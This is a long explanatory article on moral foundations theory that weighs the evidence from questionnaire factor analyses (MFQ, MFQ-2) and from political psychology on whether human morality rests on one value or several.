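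Beal (2018) gave an earlier version of the argument, under the name "existential framing", in *Raskolnikov's Confession*. Beal objects that explaining morality by moral values is circular, because it takes for granted what makes a value moral. Many values, such as comfort or beauty in a chair, are not moral. Beal argues that a moral judgment always depends on an earlier judgment that something matters for its own sake and is more than a useful tool. On this view, morality concerns how people ought to treat whatever they already regard in this way, whether it is a person, an animal, a mountain or an ideal.

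In a scenario from Haidt's earlier research, someone uses a national flag to clean a toilet in private. Pluralists point out that some people condemn this although it harms nobody, while some monists reply that those people imagine a harm. Beal thinks the important difference is in how people see the flag. Someone who sees it as a piece of cloth useful for public expression has no reason to object to what happens to it in private, but someone who sees it as sacred thinks it deserves respect everywhere. On this view, calling the objection a matter of "purity" labels it without explaining why the flag deserved respect.

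Beal also argues that moral conflict does not require several values. An army officer may see the same people both as soldiers, whose role is to protect others, and as human beings, whose lives matter apart from any military purpose. Even if the officer cared only about preventing harm, these two views could lead to conflicting judgments. *The polyphony principle* (2022) argues more generally that a single action can support both positive and negative judgments without contradiction, depending on which details a person attends to. The witness to the stolen phone may similarly see the thief as a friend and as someone who has wronged a shopkeeper. If Beal is right, feeling torn is poor evidence for pluralism about values.

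Pluralists can reasonably answer the charge of circularity by saying that foundations help produce frames. A moral foundation might be part of the reason a child comes to see a flag as sacred or a leader as worthy of respect. A monist who explains morality by harm could similarly say that to see a flag as sacred is to see it as something that can be hurt. Neither answer shows that Beal is wrong about how people make a particular judgment, but both leave open why some ways of seeing things are so much more common than others.

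Beal's disagreement with Haidt is also narrower than it first appears. In 2018, Beal accepted Haidt's case for more than one irreducible value but argued that it did not go deep enough. Beal and Gogia's later model makes the stronger claim that abstract moral values are side effects of how people perceive objects along a few morally relevant dimensions. On this model, psychologists should count dimensions instead of values, but they can still ask whether those dimensions vary separately or reduce to one.

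## Questionnaires: how many dimensions people's moral concerns form

Psychologists have usually tried to find out whether moral concerns vary separately by asking thousands of people about their moral views and looking at which answers go together. Most of this research uses the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), which Jesse Graham, Haidt and four colleagues published in 2011. It has 30 scored questions, six for each of the five foundations, and they come in two types. In the first half, participants rate how relevant various considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). In the second half, they rate how strongly they agree with moral statements, again from 0 to 5. Here are some examples in shortened form:

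| Foundation | How relevant is it... | How far do you agree that... |
|---|---|---|
| Care | whether someone suffered emotionally | compassion for those who suffer is the most crucial virtue |
| Fairness | whether some people were treated differently from others | it is wrong that rich children inherit a lot and poor children nothing |
| Loyalty | whether an action showed love for one's country | you are proud of your country's history |
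| Authority | whether someone conformed to society's traditions | all children need to learn respect for authority |
| Purity | whether someone acted in a way God would approve of | chastity is an important virtue |

A person's score for each foundation is the average of the six answers. *Moral foundations theory and the narrative self*, an article about how to study moral character, objects that the agreement questions are general statements, although they were meant to bring in judgments tied to a context. As a result, a high rating for chastity doesn't show whether the person thinks unchaste people hurt anyone.

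### From answers to factors

Thirty questions make 435 pairs. Each pair has a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely the two sets of answers rise and fall together. Factor analysis tries to account for all 435 correlations with a few dimensions, called factors. In the simplest version, a person's answer depends on their level on one factor, *F*, and on whatever is peculiar to the question:

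answer = *λF* + remainder

The number *λ* is the question's loading, which is high when the answers follow the factor closely. On a standardized scale, the correlation between two questions on the same factor should equal the product of their loadings, so two questions with loadings of 0.7 should correlate at 0.49. If the questions belong to different factors, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings times the correlation between those factors.

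Suppose a large survey gave the invented results below. Each cell is the average correlation between two different questions, either on the same foundation or on different ones.

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Fairness | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Loyalty | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Authority | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
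| Purity | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Two factors, one for care and fairness and one for the binding foundations, describe this table fairly well. This model predicts correlations of about 0.43 to 0.45 within each group. The actual correlations are 0.50 for questions on the same foundation and 0.40 for questions on different foundations in the same group, so the predictions are never off by more than about 0.07. Five factors reproduce the table exactly, with loadings of 0.71 and correlations between factors of 0.80 within a group and 0.20 across groups. But the averages in the table may hide divisions within a foundation. If three of the loyalty questions are about country and three about family, questions on the same topic might correlate at 0.62 and questions on different topics at 0.42. The average for loyalty would still be 0.50, but country and family would be almost as distinct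 as loyalty and authority, and a researcher would have good reason to add a sixth factor.

The choice also depends on the number of participants. With 100 people, chance commonly shifts a correlation of 0.50 by about 0.08, so the two-factor model's errors could be due to chance. With 10,000 people, the typical shift is less than 0.01, and the same errors would be clear evidence against the model.

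Researchers usually judge a model by several measures of fit. The comparative fit index (CFI) shows how much better the model fits than one in which no questions correlate. A value of 1 is perfect, and many researchers want at least 0.95. Another measure, the RMSEA, estimates the model's error while allowing for its complexity, and should be no higher than about 0.06.

### The case for five factors

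Graham's team collected 34,476 sets of answers online, mostly from Western countries. According to *Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates, 2021), the team compared models with one to six factors, and one with five factors under two broader ones. Five correlated factors fitted best. Scores on different factors were also related to different things outside the questionnaire. For instance, people with high care scores tended to be more empathetic, while those with high purity scores tended to be more easily disgusted and to attend religious services more often.

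This is reasonable evidence that five scores carry more information than one or two. But the best model's fit was poor by one measure (a CFI of 0.824) and acceptable by another (an RMSEA of 0.046). Later researchers in New Zealand and Turkey also found that five factors fit better than fewer, but still not well by the usual standards.

### Seven foundations and several other factors

Zakharin and Bates tried to find out what the five-factor model was missing. They used five sets of data with 11,496 participants in total, beginning with students and other local people in Edinburgh. None of the earlier models fitted the Edinburgh answers well. The comparative fit index (CFI) was 0.699 for two factors and 0.724 for five. Because some people give high relevance ratings or agree readily whatever the topic, they added a factor for each type of question, and the CFI rose to 0.839.

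They then split the Edinburgh sample in half, built a better model on one half and tested it on the other. The table shows how the fit improved in the first half.

| Model | CFI |
|---|---|
| Five foundations and two question types | 0.843 |
| Adding individualizing and binding factors | 0.901 |
| Adding two more foundations | 0.918 |
| Adding a factor that runs from left to right in politics | 0.950 |
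| Adding a factor for high or low answers in general | 0.963 |

Care and fairness stayed the same. Loyalty split into loyalty to country and loyalty to "clan", meaning family and immediate group. Purity split into a concern with disgusting or unnatural acts and a concern with sanctity, which covered chastity and God's approval. One authority question moved to sanctity, and another, about a soldier's duty to obey, moved to loyalty to country. The individualizing and binding factors affect the answers directly, so they sit alongside the seven foundations rather than above them in a strict hierarchy.

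The final model did better than the alternatives in the other half of the Edinburgh sample and in all four further datasets, so its advantage was not just due to chance patterns in the first half. Its CFI was above 0.95 in every dataset except a sample of 452 Chinese students, where it was 0.932. Zakharin and Bates had also set a threshold of 0.95 for a related measure, the TLI, but the model reached that threshold in only one of the four further datasets.

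The table gives less support to the number seven than the headline result suggests. Adding the two new foundations raised the CFI by only 0.017, less than the other additions combined. The full model has 13 factors, only seven of which are foundations. The last factor is especially hard to interpret because it might reflect a general concern with morality, which would interest monists, or just a habit of giving high ratings. The MFQ has no questions worded in the opposite direction, so these data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

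Other researchers have also found that the type of question matters. In *Measuring Morality*, Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023) analysed answers from 464,229 people and found that their model fit much better once it allowed for question type. Francis (2023) found only two factors among Muslim participants, one made up of relevance questions and the other of agreement questions, each covering all five foundations.

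The same people's answers can form a different number of factors on different questionnaires. *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale* reports answers from 1,496 students to Dutch versions of two questionnaires based on the theory. Five factors worked for the Sacredness Scale but were too many for a 20-question version of the MFQ, in which fairness and purity correlated very highly. The number of factors therefore probably reflects the questionnaire as well as the students' moral concerns.

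### Whether the questions work the same way everywhere

Comparing groups requires what psychologists call measurement invariance, which means that the questions measure the same thing in the same way in each group. To see what can go wrong, one can add a starting point, *a*, to the earlier formula:

answer = *a* + *λF* + remainder

Researchers first check that the same questions belong together in every group (configural invariance), then that the loadings, *λ*, are equal (metric invariance), and finally that the starting points are equal (scalar invariance). A thermometer that always reads three degrees too high still shows correctly that today is warmer than yesterday, but its readings can't be compared with those of an accurate thermometer in another city. Similarly, people in a community where everyone talks about God may rate the question about God's approval highly, which would raise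 their average purity score above another community's even if both care equally about purity.

Davis and colleagues compared Black and White Americans in 2016. The five-factor model fitted poorly in a sample with more Black participants than earlier studies had included. Zakharin and Bates report that scalar invariance also failed, so it is unsafe to compare the two groups' average scores. That failure does not show that Black Americans have a different number of moral concerns. The poor fit is only weak evidence that they do, because the model also fitted many largely White samples poorly.

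Tests across countries seem to contradict each other. In one, 8,055 people in 27 countries answered the 20-question version. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of personality measures, reports that the five-factor model failed to converge, meaning that the computer could not find a usable solution. In each of the first nine countries the researchers analysed, some factors had estimated correlations above 1, which is impossible and usually means that a model has too many factors.

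In 2019, Doğruyol and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion, that the five-factor model is stable across Western and non-Western cultures, but the two studies' results disagree less than their conclusions. The 2019 study combined data from 30 societies into two large groups, Western and non-Western, and the five-factor model had a CFI of 0.94 in both. Combining countries this way can hide differences between, say, Japan and Nigeria. Zakharin and Bates also note that the data contained only the relevance questions, which removes the problem of mixing two types of question. The loadings still differed between the groups, so "stable" here means that the same questions belonged together.

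### The revised questionnaire

Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, tested a new version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the MFQ-2, in 25 populations. They wanted it to work better outside WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) societies, which psychologists have studied most. Kara-Yakoubian (2024), in *Decoding morality across cultures*, an article for the news site PsyPost, called the research a "mega-study".

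They also wanted to fix the treatment of fairness. Critics had said the theory neglected people's objections to inequality, and other researchers had found that a concern with proportionality was distinct from all five original scores. The MFQ-2 therefore has six questions on equality and six on proportionality. Someone who scores high on equality might agree that the world would be better if everyone earned the same, while someone who scores high on proportionality might agree that hard workers should end up with more money.

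Atari and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.21 between equality and proportionality scores across 19 countries, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. If the two concerns were opposite ends of one scale, the correlation should be strongly negative. In Belgium, knowing someone's views on equality is almost no help in predicting their views on merit. The results also count against the team's own 2013 argument that equality is just what proportionality requires when everyone has contributed equally. If that fully explained people's concern for equality, one would expect the two scores to rise and fall together.

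However, the equality factor covers less than its name suggests. Four of its six questions concern money or income, and the three with the highest loadings all describe a world where people have roughly the same amount of money. A question about sharing the rewards of joint work equally had a loading of only 0.38. Someone could want equal treatment before the law, or an equal vote, and still score low.

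### How well six factors fit

Atari and colleagues started with 116 possible questions and cut them to 50 through three rounds of testing in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China. They then gave the 50 to 3,902 people in 19 other countries and kept 36, six for each foundation. Participants rate how well each statement describes them, and this single format replaces the two earlier types of question.

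The six-factor model had a CFI of 0.979, compared with 0.824 in 2011, but it allowed each question to load on all six factors. When Atari and colleagues tied each question to its own factor and tested all 19 countries together, the CFI was 0.896. They consider this a good fit, although it is below the usual threshold. Some purity questions also worked badly. For example, the statement that people should treat the body like a temple loaded more strongly on authority (0.37) than on purity (0.21).

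To compare countries, Atari and colleagues used a method that allows some differences in how the questions work, as long as no more than 25% of the starting points differ. Care, equality, proportionality and authority were well under that limit, and loyalty was just under it at 24.6%. Purity exceeded it at 39.5%, so they advise caution in comparing countries on purity.

The way they chose the questions also limits what we can conclude from the good fit. They decided on six foundations in advance, wrote questions for each, and dropped 14 of the last 50 because those questions loaded on more than one factor. This is a sensible way to build a measure, but a question that draws on both loyalty and authority may accurately reflect how people think, and removing such questions makes the foundations look more separate than they are.

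Even after this selection, the binding foundations overlapped considerably. In a further sample, mostly American, people's authority scores on the MFQ-2 correlated at 0.70 with their authority scores on the original MFQ, and at 0.64 with their loyalty scores. The MFQ-2 did predict traits and attitudes, such as empathy and religiosity, better than the original. On average, it accounted for 37% of the variation in 30 such scores, compared with 30% for the original.

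### One cluster or two

Atari and colleagues then examined how the six scores were connected in each country, using a method that groups strongly linked scores. In an American sample, care and equality formed one cluster, and proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity formed another. Ireland and New Zealand had the same two clusters. Peru also had two, but equality was in the same cluster as purity. In the other 16 countries, all six foundations formed a single cluster. The division into individualizing and binding foundations may therefore describe some English-speaking countries better than it describes people in general.

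Atari and colleagues take the variety of these networks as support for pluralism, and object that monists have not explained why humans should have only one morality. But a monist could cite the single cluster in 16 of 19 countries as support for monism. Neither interpretation is reliable, because a habit of giving high ratings would also make all six scores correlate.

Authority had the strongest connections to the other foundations in 14 of the 19 countries. Someone who thinks all morality comes down to harm might have expected care to have the strongest connections. But authority may be well connected simply because its questions are broad, covering parents, elders, leaders and tradition.

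### Later tests of the MFQ-2

Researchers have since tried the new questionnaire in several more countries. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 in the Turkish context* (2024) supported six factors. In *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation*, Wild, Fobi and Möhring (2025) report that an analysis of British and American answers did too, except that loyalty divided into loyalty to one's group and loyalty to one's nation. Zakharin and Bates had found almost the same division with the original questions, so it is one of the better-supported changes to the list.

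Wild and colleagues analysed answers from 1,049 trainee teachers in Ghana. A six-factor model fitted best, with a CFI of 0.980, but a two-factor model reached 0.958 and a single-factor model 0.956. Even the single-factor model's CFI was above the usual threshold, though its RMSEA of 0.062 was slightly too high. (Their estimation method tends to produce high CFIs, so these figures are better compared with each other than with those from 2011.) When they grouped the six foundations under individualizing and binding factors, the two broader factors correlated at 0.97, which made them practically the same. Only equality was weakly related to its broader factor, with a loading of 0.41, while the other five foundations all had loadings above 0.90.

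These Ghanaian teachers therefore differ mainly along one general dimension of moral concern, plus a separate one for equality. This result fits pluralism less well than the success of the six-factor model suggests, although the participants were students at one university and their answers to the purity questions were not very consistent.

The newest studies have so far added little on the number of factors. *The Spanish moral foundations questionnaire-2* (Magallares, Frisari and Catena-Fernández, 2026) reports adequate reliability in four studies, meaning that answers on each foundation were reasonably consistent. Consistent answers do not show that the foundations are separate, since a questionnaire that asked about care six times under six names would also be reliable. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (Musa, Müller and Hopp, March 2026) is a plan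 to test the factors and measurement invariance with about 1,200 people. Because the researchers committed to their methods before collecting the results, they will have less room to adjust the model until it fits.

### Curry's seven factors

Curry, whose theory derives morality from seven kinds of cooperation, published a rival questionnaire with Matthew Jones Chesters and Caspar van Lissa in 2019. It has relevance and agreement questions like those in the original MFQ, but they cover the values on his list. Across four studies, the answers supported seven factors that matched the theory. The same researchers tested the MFQ on 1,042 people in Britain. Even after they allowed for the two types of question, its CFI was only 0.910, and they rejected it as a measure of five foundations.

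This was a fair criticism of the MFQ, but it does not make seven the right number. Factor analysis can show that a set of questions falls into more or fewer groups than intended, but it cannot reveal a concern that nobody asked about. Curry's team found a property factor after writing questions about property, which Haidt's team could not have found because they wrote none. Curry's questionnaire likewise has no purity factor because his list omits purity.

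Landy and Bartels (2018) told participants that someone had committed one kind of wrong and asked how likely that person was to commit another. They used the answers to map how moral violations relate to each other, then compared the map with a model based on moral foundations theory. This method shows how ordinary people group wrongs, but it measures how they judge them only indirectly, because someone may expect thieves to be liars without condemning theft and lying for the same reason.

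### Differences between people and the workings of one mind

Factors describe how people differ. If everyone in a country cared equally about suffering, the care questions would produce no factor, even if care were the most important part of every person's morality.

A correlation across people can even be reversed within one person. Skilled typists tend to be both faster and more accurate than beginners, so speed and accuracy go together across people. But any one typist who speeds up will make more mistakes. Similarly, people who score high on loyalty may also score high on proportionality, but someone who values both may still have to give up some of one for the other when a police officer asks about a friend who has stolen a phone.

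Upbringing can also make separate moral concerns correlate. A child in a devout family may learn chastity, obedience and patriotism from the same parents and sermons. People who care more about one of the three would then tend to care more about the others, even if each had its own evolved basis.

Independent scores do not refute monism either. People might all condemn an act only when they see a victim, but disagree about who can be one. Some might think that God or the nation can be wronged, and others that only people and animals can. Their purity and loyalty scores could then vary separately from their care scores, although they all judge in the same way. The low correlation between equality and proportionality does rule out a simpler monism, in which people just have more or less of a single moral concern. To test the subtler kind, researchers have to find out whom people think a wrongful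 act has hurt, which none of these questionnaires measures.

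## Political disagreement: different values or different views of who is harmed

Moral foundations theory became famous for a finding about American politics. In *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations*, Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009) reported that liberals (in American usage, people on the left) endorse care and fairness more strongly than the other three foundations, while conservatives endorse all five more equally.

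The researchers gave participants early versions of the questionnaire and asked how much money they would want for violating a foundation, for instance by kicking a dog hard in the head. They also counted words related to each foundation in the sermons of liberal and conservative churches. *Warning Bell* (Graham, Englander and colleagues, 2012) reports that every method produced the same basic pattern. The sermons are useful evidence because the preachers were not answering a psychologist's questions.

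The size of the difference depends on who takes part. In one group of visitors to YourMorals.org, the researchers' own website, the correlations between ideology and the five foundations ranged from 0.31 to 0.56 in strength. Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues (2021), in *Moral foundations and political orientation*, pooled 89 samples with 33,804 people and compared them with 192,870 visitors to the website. They confirmed the pattern but found that the website's figures looked inflated, partly because its visitors were unusually interested in politics. Castilla-Estévez (2026), in *Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA*, then combined 175 samples from outside the United States, with 96,851 people in total, and found these average correlations:

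| Foundation | Correlation with being conservative or right-wing |
|---|---|
| Care | −0.15 |
| Fairness | −0.24 |
| Loyalty | 0.28 |
| Authority | 0.39 |
| Purity | 0.36 |

With correlations of this size, the scores of people on the left and right overlap a great deal. If the scores follow a bell curve, the more right-wing of two people picked at random will have the higher authority score about 63% of the time, and the more left-wing will have the higher care score only about 55% of the time. When participants in *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* answered as they thought a typical liberal or conservative would, they got the direction of the differences right but exaggerated their size.

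The correlations also vary from place to place. Castilla-Estévez found that fairness divides left from right more sharply in individualistic countries, and that purity divides them less in countries with traditional values. In a post for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Kivikangas adds that liberals and conservatives are more alike when they have little interest in politics, and that Black and Hispanic respondents with little interest did not differ by ideology. This counts somewhat against the idea that moral intuitions lead people to become liberal or conservative, since people who ignore politics have intuitions too. But these people may choose a political label almost at random, which would weaken any correlation.

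A single left-right scale leaves some people out. In *Understanding Libertarian Morality* (2012), Ravi Iyer and colleagues studied nearly 12,000 self-described libertarians. The libertarians scored roughly as low as liberals on the binding foundations and roughly as low as conservatives on care and fairness, and they valued individual liberty most. Since libertarians are low on both concern for individuals and concern for groups, the two are not opposite ends of one scale.

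### Why the pattern seemed to favour pluralism

Haidt and Graham (2007) had already drawn the pluralist conclusion in *When Morality Opposes Justice*. They wrote that, as a first approximation, justice and related virtues make up half of the moral world for liberals but only a fifth for conservatives. They thought conservative voters puzzled liberals because liberals did not recognize those voters' other concerns as moral.

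Liberals score higher on care and fairness, and conservatives score higher on loyalty, authority and purity. Pluralists can argue from this pattern that people respond to at least two things when they judge acts. If everyone judged by a single value, a group that cared more about it would give higher ratings to everything, and the differences would not run in opposite directions.

This works against the simplest kind of monism only if liberals and conservatives see the same facts. They might share one value but disagree about which acts threaten it.

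Even without that problem, the argument would not show that there are five foundations. Conservatives give more weight to loyalty, authority and purity than liberals do, so comparing the two groups gives no reason to count these as three concerns instead of one.

### Whether morals shape politics or politics shapes morals

Haidt and his colleagues usually treat the foundations as a source of political views, so someone with strong intuitions about loyalty and authority will find conservative positions appealing. Some political scientists think that political views mostly shape moral intuitions instead. In a study of Australian twins, Kevin Smith, Peter Hatemi and their colleagues found that people's foundation scores were less stable over time than their political attitudes. Haidt replied that the researchers had improvised a very short measure around 2008 and switched to a better one around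 2010, so their data couldn't support any conclusion about stability.

*Ideology Justifies Morality* (Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith, 2019) tested this again with three panel surveys, which question the same people more than once. The samples were more than a thousand Americans from a national election survey, more than 400 Australians and several hundred Americans recruited online, according to Penn State's *Political affiliation may help drive and shape a person's morals*. Political attitudes were again more stable than foundation scores. Ideology also predicted later foundation scores two or three times better than foundation scores predicted later ideology.

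Hatemi himself warns that prediction does not prove causation. A noisy questionnaire can by itself make politics appear to shape morals. Suppose nobody's morals or politics change between two surveys. The ideology question measures politics perfectly, but the foundation scores are so noisy that they correlate at only 0.7 between surveys and at 0.42 with ideology. If a researcher predicts each person's second foundation score from their first score and their ideology, ideology gets a weight of about 0.15, because it carries some information about people's moral concerns that the noisy first score missed. If the researcher instead predicts ideology in the second survey from the same two measures, foundation scores get a weight of zero, because the first ideology answer already predicts the second perfectly.

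Hatemi and colleagues examined whether measurement problems explained the earlier study's results and found no support for that explanation. Still, they say only that political beliefs "might" drive moral evaluations, at least as the MFQ measures them.

In *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*, Voelkel and Brandt tested the influence of politics more directly with an experiment that varied which political group the moral questions were about. Conservatives endorsed the binding foundations more than liberals did even when the questions specified a moderate group. In a second study, conservatives also endorsed care more than liberals did when the potential victims were conservatives, which reversed the usual gap. The researchers concluded that liberals and conservatives differ both in their moral values and in which groups they side with.

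If politics does shape foundation scores, comparisons between liberals and conservatives are weaker evidence of innate differences than Haidt and Graham supposed. But political influence would not mean that the foundations are a single concern. If a political movement can raise its members' loyalty scores without raising their care scores, the two can vary separately.

### Reactions that liberals do not endorse

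Liberals may score low on the binding foundations because they lack the intuitions, or because they have them and reject them. *Warning Bell* takes its title from a man in an earlier study who heard a story about two men having sex. He described an instant "warning bell" of discomfort, which he quickly discarded because it conflicted with his belief that consenting adults may do as they like. Graham, Englander and colleagues ran four studies to test whether liberals often react this way.

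The researchers first asked people to report their own intuitions. They randomly assigned 842 visitors to YourMorals.org either to complete the MFQ as usual or to give both a first gut reaction and a considered answer to each question. The two answers differed by an average of only 0.11 points on the six-point scale. Liberals' gut reactions to the binding foundations averaged 1.86, well below the midpoint of 2.5, while conservatives' averaged 3.13. As far as people could tell, their intuitions matched their principles.

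The next study measured the automatic reactions of 279 students to words. Each word flashed on a screen for 150 milliseconds, and the students then classified an adjective as positive or negative as fast as they could. People usually classify a negative adjective faster after a word they dislike. The more liberal the students were, the less negatively they rated "traitor", "revolt" and "sin" when they had time to think, but their reaction times were unrelated to their politics. Liberals' automatic reactions to these three words were as negative as their reactions to "hurt", "cruel" and "cheat".

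But liberals may react to "sin" simply because it is a negative word in English. A third study therefore used photographs. Each of 106 students saw a photograph and then judged whether a Chinese character was more or less pleasant than average. Feelings about the photograph tend to spill over onto the character even when people try to ignore them. The spillover among liberals, in standard deviations, was 0.80 for loyalty, 1.02 for authority and 0.39 for purity, compared with 0.25 for care and 0.58 for fairness. Conservatives did not react more strongly than liberals to any of the binding foundations. (A fourth study recorded brain activity and found both similarities and differences between the two groups.)

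These results suggest that liberals' low binding scores partly reflect what they have decided to endorse. This fits both the theory's claim that everyone starts with the same foundations and Hatemi's view that ideology shapes the answers people give. It fits less well with the idea that political disagreement comes from different intuitions.

There are reasons not to rely too heavily on these results. The third study had only 48 liberals and 33 conservatives, too few to rule out a modest difference. It is also unclear whether a quick emotional reaction to a photograph is a moral intuition. The participants were University of Virginia students, and one picture meant to represent disloyalty was the logo of a rival university, Virginia Tech. During the study, there was a fatal shooting at Virginia Tech, and University of Virginia students rallied in support. Afterwards, the logo no longer produced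 a negative reaction. The students' feelings about a rival had changed, but that doesn't necessarily mean their attitude to betrayal had.

Other researchers have suggested that the binding concerns are the ones that take effort. In 2011, Wright and Baril found that conservatives who were distracted or mentally tired gave these concerns less weight and so looked more like liberals. Graham, Englander and colleagues report two failed attempts to replicate this, one with 153 people and one with 2,396.

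### Binding concerns and authoritarianism

John Jost and his colleagues accept that conservatives score higher on the binding foundations but dispute what the scores measure. In their theory of ideology as motivated social cognition, people adopt political beliefs partly to meet psychological needs. Those with a strong need to reduce uncertainty and threat are drawn to conservatism because it defends a familiar social order. Haidt and Graham objected that the theory treats conservative principles as symptoms of fear instead of moral convictions.

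Strupp-Levitsky, Noorbaloochi and colleagues (2020), in *Moral "foundations" as the product of motivated social cognition*, tested whether the same needs lie behind the binding foundations. Here are some of the correlations they found among 225 students at New York University:

| | Care and fairness | Binding foundations |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Desire for definite answers (need for closure) | 0.11 | 0.35 |
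| Anxiety about death | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Belief that the economic system is fair and legitimate | −0.23 | 0.43 |

They also cite studies that link the binding foundations to prejudice, to blaming victims of crime and to right-wing authoritarianism, which combines submission to established authorities with hostility towards people who defy them. In two nationally representative samples, people surveyed shortly after the London bombings of July 2005 valued loyalty more and fairness less than people surveyed shortly before. This is better evidence that threat affects moral concerns than a correlation among students, because the respondents' values could not have caused the bombings.

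Some of the overlap with authoritarianism is unsurprising, because a questionnaire with an item on whether children should learn respect for authority will correlate to some extent with any good measure of deference. The results for death anxiety and need for closure are more informative, since those scales have no items about obedience.

Strupp-Levitsky and colleagues go further and argue that nobody has shown the binding concerns to be "genuinely moral". But where a concern comes from does not determine whether it is moral. They count care and fairness as moral even though they trace both to empathy, which is also a psychological motive. To exclude loyalty, authority and purity, they need a standard for what morality is, whereas Haidt's theory is meant to describe whatever people treat as moral. A better objection to Haidt and Graham is that conservatives score lower than liberals on care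 and fairness, as well as having a broader range of concerns. Strupp-Levitsky and colleagues say the theory's supporters have never explained these lower scores.

The critique supports monism less than one might expect, because concerns that are associated with different motives and are affected differently by a bombing seem to be of at least two kinds. If psychologists stopped calling one of the two moral, morality would become more unified, but only because they had changed the definition.

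### Assumptions of vulnerability

A more direct monist challenge appeared in 2026. Womick, Kubin and colleagues (2026), in *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, propose that everyone judges acts by whether they harm someone vulnerable, and that liberals and conservatives disagree about who is vulnerable. One of the authors is Kurt Gray, whose theory of dyadic harm inspired the research. They call people's beliefs about who is especially open to harm and mistreatment "assumptions of vulnerability", and sort the potential victims in many political debates into four clusters:

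- the environment
- the "othered", meaning marginalized groups such as immigrants and transgender people
- the powerful, such as police officers and corporate executives
- the divine, such as the Bible or a church

*New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality* (Dolan, 2026) describes most of a set of twelve studies with more than 6,000 participants. In one, 932 people rated how vulnerable three targets in each cluster were, and how immoral it was to victimize them. Liberals rated the environment and the othered as more vulnerable than conservatives did, while conservatives gave higher ratings to the powerful and the divine. The same pattern appeared among 1,832 religious Americans, and among 403 people who saw only abstract definitions of the clusters.

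The two sides mostly agreed on how the groups ranked in vulnerability. Even people on the far right rated immigrants and transgender people as more vulnerable than police officers and executives, but they saw a much smaller gap than people on the far left did. In the University at Buffalo report *Management study finds political battles stem from opposing views*, Manne (2026) therefore overstates the finding by saying that conservatives view all these groups as equally vulnerable.

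Different beliefs about victims can produce the very pattern that seemed to require several values. Suppose that liberals and conservatives both judge an act to be exactly as wrong as its target is vulnerable, and that they rate vulnerability from 1 to 5 as in this invented example:

| | Insulting an immigrant | Defacing a Bible |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Conservatives | 3.5 | 2.5 |

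Everyone in the example applies the same value, yet liberals condemn the insult more than conservatives do, and the defacement less. A psychologist who knew only how wrong each group thought the acts were might wrongly conclude that liberals valued care more and conservatives valued purity more.

To compare their account with moral foundations theory, the researchers asked 484 people for their views on eight disputed issues, including transgender rights and health insurance. Assumptions about vulnerability explained some differences in opinion that foundation scores could not, and they predicted views much better on issues about the environment and marginalized groups. Across their research, Womick and colleagues say their measure "usually" did better than moral foundations at explaining the link between ideology and moral judgment.

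The comparison favours vulnerability because the questions about it are more specific, which has little to do with monism. A question about whether immigrants are vulnerable is much closer to a dispute about immigration than a question about compassion or chastity is. Similarly, asking people how much they like olives will predict whether they order olives better than a general measure of their taste for salt, even if that taste also affects what they eat. A fairer comparison would use questions about loyalty or fairness that were just as specific to immigration.

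People may also mean different things when they call a Bible vulnerable. Some may think that God or other believers would suffer if someone defaced it. Others may use the rating to express their belief that nobody should deface it, which would repeat the moral judgment instead of explaining it. The third primary study, with 920 participants, adds to this doubt because those who saw the powerful as vulnerable also tended to score higher on right-wing authoritarianism. Some of them may call a police officer vulnerable partly to show respect for the police.

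An experiment with 506 people tested whether thinking about someone's vulnerability affects moral judgment. Everyone read about a wealthy executive who refuses to give money to a homeless person. One group first wrote about how the executive might be vulnerable, another wrote about how the homeless person might be, and a control group only read the story. Participants who had written about the executive judged the refusal less harshly, and those who had written about the homeless person judged it more harshly.

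So perceived vulnerability can change moral judgment, which the correlations alone could not show. But a pluralist would predict the same result, since refusing to help someone in need is a standard violation of the care foundation. Pluralists would have more trouble explaining the result if writing about the vulnerability of a flag or a church made people condemn its desecration more, and more trouble still if this removed the difference between liberals and conservatives.

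Another 278 people saw words from the four clusters and then guessed whether an ambiguous symbol stood for something vulnerable. This resembles the test with Chinese characters in *Warning Bell*, but unlike in that test, the automatic responses differed by politics. The two results are compatible, because a liberal may feel warmly towards a picture of a church without thinking that churches are in danger. Together they suggest that political opponents differ more in their beliefs about victims than in their immediate likes and dislikes, at least among the Americans in these studies.

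In the most practical test, 186 people chose between pairs of real charities that would receive money according to their choices. They tended to choose the charity whose beneficiaries they had rated as more vulnerable. The ratings are therefore unlikely to be just political talk, though people often have several reasons for supporting a charity.

### Different weights or different perceptions

Womick and colleagues conclude that political disagreement reflects "different understandings of harm, not different foundations". Their evidence makes the first part plausible, but the second does not follow, because people could have several foundations and also disagree about who is vulnerable. Voelkel and Brandt's results suggest such a mixture, since the gap in care depended on whose welfare was at stake, while the gap in the binding foundations persisted for a moderate group.

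The difficulty is that a moral judgment depends both on how much someone cares about a kind of wrong and on how much of it they see in the act. In the simplest case, one can write this as:

judgment = weight × perceived violation

If conservatives rate the wrongness of flag-burning at 4 on average and liberals rate it at 2, conservatives might give loyalty twice the weight, or they might give harm the same weight as liberals do and see twice as much of it. Average ratings show only the product of the weight people give a concern and how much of it they see in the act. Surveying a hundred thousand people makes the estimate of that product more precise but doesn't separate its two parts.

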